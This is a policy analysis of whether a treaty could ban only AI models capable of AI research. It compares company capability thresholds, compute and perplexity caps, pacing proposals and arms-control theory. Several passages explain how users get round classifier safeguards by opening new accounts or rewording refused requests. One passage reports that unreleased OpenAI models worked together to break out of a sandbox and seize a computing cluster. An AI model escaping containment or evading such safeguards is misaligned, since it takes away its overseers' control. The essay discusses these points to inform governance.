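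False alarms also add up during long tasks. If an AI agent sends 200 harmless requests in a session, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag is 18%. Requests in the same session resemble each other, so the real risk would be lower for most sessions and much higher for a few. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a downloaded paper might trigger a switch to a weaker model. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on that model until the user changes it back.

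A provider can wrongly flag far fewer requests by considering who is sending them. Suppose that all 3,000 targeted requests come from a group of organizations that together send 100,000 requests, and that the provider runs the classifier only on that group. The classifier still catches 2,850 targeted requests but wrongly flags only 97 others, so about 97% of its flags are correct. Anthropic's help page for the Opus models says that the company is starting to consider signals of how much it trusts an account. However, a developer determined to break the terms can get around this by opening new accounts or buying access through another company.

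Such a developer can also reword a refused request and try again. If a classifier misses 5% of targeted requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The true chance is lower because a classifier that recognizes one version will probably recognize similar ones. Anthropic charges for refusals partly to make repeated attempts more expensive.

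### What a blocked user loses

The classifiers appear to have little effect on most customers. Anthropic found that Fable 5's scores were broadly comparable to those of Mythos 5, its less restricted twin, wherever the classifiers didn't trigger. At launch, Anthropic said that all the safeguards together triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most of those sessions probably involved cybersecurity and biology.

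The filters sometimes made absurd mistakes at first. On June 10, an Understanding AI writer asked "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model, presumably by the biology filter, though Anthropic soon fixed this. The filters also have a drawback for customers who never trigger them. To run the classifiers, Anthropic stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and for up to two years if it flags a violation. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of Fable 5 for this reason.

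The safeguard may not slow a rival developer much either. In the earlier example of a 100-day project, a model that made 70 days of engineering ten times faster cut the total to 37 days. If 10 of those 70 days are spent on restricted tasks, and the developer has no AI help with them, the project takes 6 + 10 + 30 = 46 days, which is 2.2 times as fast as without AI. If the fallback model makes the restricted work five times faster, the project takes 38 days, one more than with no safeguard. The safeguard would slow a company preparing a very large training run more, because the company would spend more of its time on restricted tasks.

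Anthropic's examples are also nearly all large-scale engineering. They don't include choosing a hypothesis, designing a fair comparison or interpreting a surprising result. A team testing whether to remove near-duplicate documents from its training data could probably get Fable 5.2's help with most of the project.

The fallback model has also improved. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 in June and now go to Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes as close to Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price. Opus 5 has no restriction on AI development, so users can now get a model almost as capable as Fable 5 to help with the work that Anthropic restricted on Fable 5 in June.

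TasteVal gives a rough estimate of the remaining gap. Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.30, and Opus 5, the model it falls back to, has 1.29. At the recent pace of one doubling every three months, that difference is about two and a half months of progress. The estimate is rough because the intervals are wide and choosing experiments is a different skill from building training infrastructure. Anthropic's rule seems to delay its customers' access to the best help by a few months rather than hold that help at a fixed level. A government that wanted a fixed limit couldn't keep upgrading the fallback, so its rule would deny users more capability with each new generation of models.

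### From use to ability

The case is good evidence that a provider can restrict a narrow set of uses without making its model much worse for most people. This restriction is an activity cap, but the objection to a research-only ban is about capability caps. Anthropic never removed the model's research ability, so the case doesn't test premise 3, that nobody knows how to remove only that ability.

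The newer models work the same way. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Vetted outsiders get relaxed safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for the life sciences and, later, cybersecurity, but the card doesn't promise them unrestricted help with AI development. Anthropic's own staff use its models for that work every day. Someone with a copy of the weights would need no fine-tuning to restore the ability, unlike in the biology experiments.

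The timing of Anthropic's restrictions is weak evidence for entanglement. The company left Opus 5 without a filter on AI development but added one to Opus 5.5, which performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*. The need for the filter seems to have arisen as general ability increased, as premise 1 would predict. But Anthropic might have made the same choice after testing research skills alone, or to treat similarly capable products consistently.

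The abandoned version of the safeguard came closer to separating abilities because it used steering vectors and fine-tuning to change how the model works, while a fallback only sends the request elsewhere. Anthropic expected these changes, while active, to have little effect on Fable 5 beyond making it worse at developing frontier models, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If that expectation was correct, it would count against premise 3. But Anthropic published no scores to support this forecast, and the changes only had to work on the few requests that a classifier had already picked out. Anthropic could test the premise by applying the same changes to every request, then publishing the model's scores on AI research and on ordinary programming.

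## How company policies and treaty drafts define the line

A ban on research-capable models has to define "research-capable". Several AI companies have tried to define it because their safety policies tie extra precautions to AI research ability, and scientists have tried in lists of red lines. Other drafters regulate something else, such as computing power or how a company uses its models.

To work as promised, a research-only ban would need a definition that permits one model and prohibits another with equal coding and reasoning ability.

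### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. A model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at up to five times the cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress. If Anthropic spent $1 billion a year on researchers, a model that could do all their work for $4 billion would cross the threshold, even though it would cost more than the researchers.

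The 2025 version of the policy defined "dramatic" as roughly 1,000-fold growth in a single year in effective training compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and it set the threshold at two years of that growth (35²) in one year. A model that crossed the threshold would need at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing its weights.

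OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognize this either by a research agent better than any human scientist or by new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months in a row. The framework's example is an advance like that from o1 to o3 in four weeks. OpenAI has to tighten security when a model reaches High, and at Critical it has to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

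The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also has two levels. The company reaches the lower level when its use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. A model reaches the higher level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Both levels call for tighter security, and DeepMind also reviews the safety of using such models widely inside the company. A model that could replace researchers at three times their cost would therefore cross Anthropic's line but not DeepMind's higher one.

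These companies all set their thresholds by whether a model could do a researcher's whole job, or by how fast their own research was going, rather than by a list of skills. The pace of research depends on chips and staff as well as the model, so it isn't a property of the model itself. In Ryan Greenblatt's rough model, a company with a fixed supply of chips needs a 3.5-fold gain in labour to double its pace. If its chips for experiments double too, a twofold gain is enough. A company with many chips could therefore cross the threshold using the same weights that leave a company with fewer chips below it.

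### Where Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra stand

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the company's threshold, and in July it judged the same of Opus 5. On September 1, it rated the research risk from Mythos 5.1 as low because the model performed well below Anthropic's human researchers and progress was in line with recent trends.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR (2026) tested the model in September and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because it did well at training a small language model on a limited budget. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Fable 5.2 is therefore probably still below the first part of Anthropic's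 threshold.

The second part is much harder to judge. Anthropic has used a lasting doubling of the pace of progress as its threshold. METR's later assessment put the company's pace at about twice the old one, with reasonable analyses giving anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. The threshold falls in the middle of that range, so a critic could claim that Anthropic had crossed it and Anthropic could deny it, both in good faith. This argument has already begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, titled one section on the new system card "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy Threat Model 2" is Anthropic's name for the risks of automated research.

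The baseline matters as much as the number. DeepMind compares progress with that of 2020–2024, and OpenAI with that of 2024. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If a company instead compares each model with the latest trend, it can double its pace, update the trend to match, and then classify the next model as normal.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra probably meets only one of the two levels, High, under the 2025 wording. On TasteVal, its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, chose experiments about as well as the best human experts, and current coding agents write and run most of the code. A researcher from 2024 would surely have considered a system with these abilities a good research engineer.

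OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher. From o1 to o3, scores on Anthropic's general index rose 6.5 points, according to figures Anthropic published in December 2026. To reach the threshold, a company would have to gain that much every four weeks for months. Claude Mythos 5 scored only 2.4 points more than the model before it. The threshold is also set at five times the 2024 pace, while METR's best estimate for Anthropic was about two times.

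A company can still release a model that crosses its highest threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and released it with safeguards. That threshold set a condition for release, but a treaty that forbids research-capable models would need a threshold that models may not cross at all.

### Red lines drawn by scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed that no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This restriction also covers an AI system creating new systems of similar or greater ability.

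This sentence can be read in two ways. If "able" is the important word, it is a capability cap, and a model breaks the rule by having the skill even if nobody uses it. Fable 5.2 would probably comply, since METR doubts that it can do the whole job alone. If "without explicit human approval" is the important phrase, it is an activity cap, and a company can comply by having someone approve each training run. This reading permits the 26% of Anthropic's model research and development that Claude led under supervision in August, and it would permit a far higher share as long as someone kept approving the work.

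Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. Their first threshold is reached when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Developers should then keep a thorough understanding of how they train and test their systems, watch for agents that misuse computing power, and promptly tell their governments about catastrophic risks. The second threshold is reached when rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible. Developers then also need security strong enough to stop people or AI agents from stealing their critical software.

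By any ordinary meaning of "significantly", Anthropic crossed the first threshold in 2026. The precautions were already relevant, because IFP recounts that in July several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) and took over one of the company's computing clusters. The second threshold is hard to apply because it depends on a forecast of what a model could become. If METR is right about Mythos 5.2, the strongest models had probably not reached it.

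A low threshold causes little trouble here because crossing it only imposes duties. A ban that used the same wording would have taken Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra off the market.

### A treaty draft that counts arithmetic

The agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, so no one has to decide whether a model can do research. Parties would ban any run above 10^24 operations and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23. They would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring.

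A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight per token:

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model has 8 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 7.2 × 10^23 operations, just under the limit of 10^24. A run at the limit would take about a month on 1,000 H100 chips, if each averaged 40% of its top speed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times the limit. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are almost certainly above it.

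The draft would let people keep using those models but forbid training their successors, and it would restrict research into more efficient training.

The MIRI team has therefore given up on separating research from other abilities. A law firm's future model and a future AI scientist would be equally illegal if training them took the same amount of computing power. This approach doesn't help anyone who wants a narrower ban.

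### Pacing as a limit on activities

According to IFP, the July 2026 pacing letter from employees of frontier companies depends on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace it is a good response. In the letter, the signatories didn't justify these claims or define pacing. That probably made it easier to sign, since people who wanted quite different policies could support the same sentence.

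IFP interprets pacing as a set of thresholds for risky automated research activities. Companies that pass them would have incentives to move chips and staff elsewhere. Under pacing, a company could still improve its models much faster than companies do today. Pacing would apply if leaps like the one to Claude Mythos started happening weekly or daily.

That would leave Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra legal, along with nearly all their uses. But IFP hasn't chosen a threshold. It asks whether pacing should cover activities above a certain speed or those aimed at particular abilities, and it wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop guidelines.

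In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing power that a company spends on improving its models, so they have to define which uses count. Their definition has to pass three tests: cutting the restricted computing power must slow progress substantially, companies must not be able to escape the limit by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to classify an activity.

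The cuts to computing power for experiments might have to be deep. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute, halving that computing power would leave 73% of the pace if labour stayed the same. To bring a doubled pace back to normal, a regulator would have to cut computing power to 0.5^(1/0.45), or about 21%, of its original level.

Westover and Sheffield admit that the simplest definition to pass their tests would count all work by AI companies as capabilities work. They make exceptions for narrow product development, serving outside customers and some safety research, and they would rather restrict too much than too little. But they say the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. For example, a company might build practice tasks for an accounting agent and later use them to train its next general model. This is again the problem of separating AI research from everything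 else, but applied to activities instead of abilities. Mistakes do less damage here because they deprive the company of some computing power but don't make a useful model illegal.

Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations of a system call for stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because a coding model that waits for an engineer's instructions may be far less worrying than the same model running in an automated loop with access to 10,000 chips.

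### OpenAI's limit on text prediction

In September 2026, before OpenAI made its proposal, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Sam Altman said that discussing perplexity could help the companies develop the standards they had agreed to set.

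Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI mostly draws on one process, learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, a prediction score should track general progress better than tests of particular skills. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores and proposed that developers adopt common limits. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

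On November 30, Altman and Brockman supported the idea and called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". As Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a stated limit, nobody can say whether GPT-6.2 Astra would exceed it.

A prediction score such as perplexity has an advantage over a compute cap, which misses gains from better training methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity for this reason.

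Comparing companies is harder because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 500 (the sum of the negative log-probabilities). One company's system divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 250 | 2.0 | *e*^2.0 = 7.4 |
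| Second company | 200 | 2.5 | *e*^2.5 = 12.2 |

The second model looks much worse but isn't. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, but not another that Mowshowitz raises, which is that companies train on different data and a model does better on text like its training data.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but listed three drawbacks to a limit based on loss (the logarithm of perplexity).

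The most serious problem is that the measure comes from pretraining and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the figures, which use Anthropic's general index, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | General score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
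| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3.

OpenAI's own perplexity curve is an even bigger problem for a ban on AI research ability. Mowshowitz points out that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A cap on perplexity would have treated the two almost identically, even though models went from writing short pieces of code to planning and running experiments in that time. Perplexity has become more informative since then, because OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2.

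The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer could cheat by changing its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as strong, which would cost almost nothing. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with automatic rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that developers stuck at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

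The MIRI draft partly addresses the problem of reinforcement learning with a separate limit on further training, and OpenAI could add something similar. Kaplan would instead track three more things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure is the closest either company comes in this exchange to a line based on AI research, but it has the same problem as Anthropic's own policy, because it measures the company rather than the model.

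### How the height of the line changes the result

A ban with a low threshold, such as one on any model that "significantly accelerates AI development", would already cover the strongest models in December 2026. A ban on models that can replace a whole research staff would not cover them. If the threshold were a doubling of the pace of progress, it would be unclear whether they were covered.

TasteVal can show how much time a higher line would buy. Suppose a treaty forbids any model that chooses experiments *k* times as efficiently as the best human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 2.3 in October 2026, and the frontier had been doubling about every three months. If that continued, the cap would start to bind after:

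months = 3 × log₂(*k* / 2.3)

A cap at 4 would bind in about two and a half months, and a cap at 16 in a little over eight. Quadrupling the cap delays that point by only six months, so if negotiators spent a year arguing over the right number, the frontier could pass every number they considered.

This is an extrapolation from a narrow test, and progress may slow. A high line also has the advantages of permitting today's products and leaving time to develop safeguards before it binds. Its weakness is that much of the acceleration happens below it, as it did at Anthropic.

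Waiting for proof adds a further delay, because OpenAI's Critical level requires AI progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. In three months at that speed, the company would make as much progress as it would in 15 months at the 2024 rate, before anyone could confirm that it had crossed the line.

### The legal objection to bans defined by outcome

Some proposed bans name only the result they are meant to prevent. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), for example, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it is safe. This is clear as a political demand, but as law it runs into the problem of fair notice, because people must be able to tell in advance whether what they plan to do is forbidden. In *Connally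 v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court held that a law is too vague if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning.

A developer starting a large training run would often have to guess how good the model will be at AI research. Kaplan says that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This helps, but reinforcement learning adds abilities later, and general strength doesn't determine research ability. Mowshowitz quotes MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

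The law professor Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares two ways to draft a law. A rule, such as a speed limit, defines what is forbidden before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves that to a judge afterwards. Kaplow argues that rules take more work to write but are better for conduct that occurs often, because drafters only have to define it once. Large training runs are rare and differ from one another, which favours a standard. But a judge who decides afterwards that a model is illegal can't undo its creation, and by then somebody may have copied the weights.

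Arms control treaties have dealt with uncertain outcomes before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Since engineers can't predict the size of an explosion exactly, the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. That tolerance was acceptable because an explosion slightly over the limit is soon over, but a model slightly over a limit can go on doing research for as long as someone runs it.

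The objection therefore doesn't rule out a capability cap, but it gives drafters a reason to base the cap on something a developer can measure before or during training. The usual measures are computing power and loss, and neither distinguishes AI research from other work. A treaty could also require developers to get a license for each large training run, test the model's research ability during the run, and stop if scores rose too high. That would give developers fair notice, if governments could agree on a reliable test.

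### The texts side by side

The last column shows how each text applies to the evidence above. Only some of its entries reflect a ruling by a company or an evaluator.

| Text | What it regulates | Threshold | Consequence | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Replacement of research staff, or pace of progress | Whole staff at up to five times the cost, or dramatic acceleration | Stronger security, in the 2025 version | Fable 5.2 probably below on replacement; unclear on pace |
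| OpenAI's framework, High | Help to each researcher | A strong mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Stronger security | GPT-6.2 Astra probably over |
| OpenAI's framework, Critical | Full automation of AI research | Better than any human scientist, or five times the 2024 pace for months | Halt until safeguards are specified | Probably below |
| Google DeepMind, lower level | Pace of progress | About twice the 2020–2024 rate | Stronger security and a safety review | Near the line, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is a guide |
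| Google DeepMind, higher level | Replacement of any AI research team | Full automation at similar cost | Stronger security and a safety review | Probably below |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Self-improvement | Possible without human approval and assistance | Prohibition | Probably legal on either reading |
| Clymer and colleagues, first threshold | Automation of AI development | "Significant" | Oversight and disclosure | Over |
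| Clymer and colleagues, second threshold | Autonomous improvement | Rapid route to catastrophic capabilities | Security against theft | Probably below |
| Scher and colleagues | Training operations and research | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training | Ban on larger runs | Still usable, but no successors |
| IFP | Risky automated research activities | Not yet set | Incentives to move chips and staff elsewhere | Legal |
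| Westover and Sheffield | Computing power spent on improving models | Not yet set | Limit on that spending | Legal |
| Pachocki and OpenAI | Perplexity | Not yet set | No crossing until monitoring improves | Unknown |
| Kaplan | Loss, finished ability, evasion of monitoring, research speed-up | Not yet set | Supports the pacing of new models | Unknown |

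## What states and companies would be asked to give up

A treaty binds a country only after the country ratifies it. In the United States that takes the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of 100 can block it. A government that signed a ban on research-capable models would have to convince its legislature that the ban was worth losing the models and letting foreign inspectors in to check that they were gone.

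### A theory from arms control

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe study the drawbacks of inspection. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, yet states have agreed to limit only some of these technologies. Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to explain why.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether countries develop and deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When the versions are hard to tell apart, verifying a treaty requires closer inspection.

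Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If it is used almost everywhere, inspectors checking one thing can learn about many others. A visit to a civilian drone factory, for example, might reveal trade secrets and show an enemy where a country could build military drones.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies. Some of them changed category over the years, which makes 29 cases.

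| Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | Integration | Cases | Cases with an agreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Yes | High | 16 | 16, three of them imposed on defeated countries | Warships |
| No | Low | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
| No | High | 5 | 1, without verification | Space technology since 1970 |

They call the last row the "dead zone". A treaty there needs intrusive inspections, which states refuse because they would reveal too much. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Reagan administration considered inspections an unacceptable risk to other secrets.

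Military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space launchers had become much larger. The Americans dropped their demand, and the two countries went on to reach agreements.

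### Where research-capable AI belongs

The same two questions apply to AI, with "AI research" in place of "military use" and "ordinary work" in place of "civilian use". Distinguishability is very low, because the same file on the same chips can do research or draft contracts, depending on what the user types. The most promising way to tell the two uses apart is by how models are deployed, because a company that automates its research has to connect them to its training code and a great many chips.

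Business use of AI is high and rising. A quarter of US businesses use it, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The effect on profits is more limited, with only 37% of companies in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reporting any effect on operating profit.

Research-capable AI therefore belongs in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall there too, because any sign of its purpose would be deep inside the software, which states would not want to show to a rival.

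But Vaynman and Volpe built the theory for weapons and left out technologies that only support or improve other arms, partly because states had little to gain from limiting them. Most of these technologies would also have been in the dead zone, and no agreement limits them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger. AI research is more like these enabling technologies than like a missile, so the record of arms control is an imperfect guide to it.

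The edge of the dead zone is also a matter of judgment. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores, but put only biotechnology in the dead zone. They rate both as widely used by industry, little used by armed forces, and hard to sort into military and civilian uses. The 1993 chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections, which the chemical industry accepted after pressing for protection of its trade secrets. Heavy civilian use alone evidently doesn't rule out a treaty. AI is a harder case because armed forces are adopting it widely too.

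### The money at stake

The theory treats integration mainly as a source of secrets, but legislators would probably care at least as much about lost income. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the commitments make sense only if revenue grows a great deal. Cloud companies, chipmakers and builders are counting on that money and would all have reason to lobby against a cap.

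Much of the revenue appears to depend on coding. In the same quarter, users on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who didn't use its programming tool, Claude Code, spent an average of less than $75 a month (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). The top 5% of Enterprise users on Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*). If five employees in an office of 100 spent $1,500 a month each and the other 95 spent $75 each, the five would bring in slightly more revenue than the 95.

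About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage charges rather than subscriptions, and coding agents use far more computing than chats do. A cap that damaged coding would therefore probably hurt the customers who pay most, though these figures don't give coding's exact share of revenue.

### Freezing new models or withdrawing old ones

The cost of a ban depends on whether it only freezes development or also requires companies to withdraw existing models. The table starts from Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17 billion and compares the loss under each kind of ban a year later. It assumes that a company's revenue stays at today's level under a freeze and falls to zero if the company has to withdraw its models.

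| Growth per quarter without a ban | Quarterly revenue after a year | Loss from a freeze | Loss from withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $17 billion | $0 | $17 billion |
| 10% | $25 billion | $8 billion | $25 billion |
| 47% (the third-quarter rate) | $79 billion | $62 billion | $79 billion |

When growth is slow, a freeze means giving up much less than withdrawal does. At the third-quarter growth rate, it already means giving up almost 80% as much. That rate probably won't last, since growth was 144% in the second quarter.

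Both columns overstate the loss. Developers would keep gaining customers for frozen models, because three-quarters of US businesses haven't adopted AI yet, and a company that had to withdraw its best models could sell weaker ones. The public would also lose less than the developers. If nobody could release a better model, companies would have to compete more on price. They already do so to some extent. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Under a freeze, a hospital or law firm might pay less each year for today's models, while the developers' investors lost most of the growth they had paid for.

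Withdrawing models has a small precedent. US export controls made Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks in the summer of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A government can evidently take a frontier model off the market at short notice, and Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter. But the suspension was brief and affected only the newest models, which few customers relied on yet. Permanently withdrawing every research-capable model would be far more disruptive.

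### What governments have said

In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to agree on common standards. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The states would then decide what to do.

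The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, but not the United States or China. They wanted to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. A ban meant to cover only AI research ability would be hard to reconcile with that goal if it turned out to cover all frontier models.

In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) replied for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Brakel welcomed the proposed institution but wanted countries to press companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement until research had made it safe. Brakel also wanted countries to invest meanwhile in hardware that could verify a later deal between the United States and China. The demand on companies would limit what they do with their models, so it is an activity cap.

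In November, six governments signed a declaration with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies that does not require the companies to give up a product. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and said they wanted advanced AI to be "widely available to all".

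Developers could comply with Britain's proposal and still build and run models capable of AI research, although it sounds closer to a limit on such research. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which would give the people who build and run models duties covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

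The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have shown less interest in joint limits. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that European and Canadian leaders regard the United States as reluctant to address AI's risks. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, summed up the American president's view as "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition". That is a critic's paraphrase, and the administration has restricted models at home and signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies. China proposed a world organization for AI cooperation in 2025, but cooperation could mean either sharing technology or limiting it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart over the summer's G7 and UN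 meetings.

### What the public wants

Voters are more worried than these texts suggest. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

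In January 2025, 63% of British adults polled by YouGov supported prohibiting AI systems that can make themselves smarter or more powerful. ControlAI, which campaigns for such limits, commissioned the poll.

These answers would help a government defend a ban, but none of the questions mentioned what people would lose under one. Someone who thinks that AI is developing too fast might welcome a freeze but be angry about losing a tool they use at work. A pollster could test this by describing the consequences and asking the same people about both. Opinion also varies by region. In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

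### Whether entanglement makes a ban unratifiable

Critics of a research-only ban can make a strong case from this evidence. The technology is in the dead zone, the skill the ban targets overlaps with the one that earns the most money, and the leaders most worried about AI have asked for testing and oversight. In December 2026, 67 senators seem unlikely to vote for a cap low enough to take models already on sale off the market.

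Calling a ban permanently "unratifiable" is too strong. Vaynman and Volpe hold everything except technology constant, but they accept that politics also matters. They note that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave both superpowers a reason to manage nuclear risks. A serious accident caused by automated AI research could likewise change votes on a ban.

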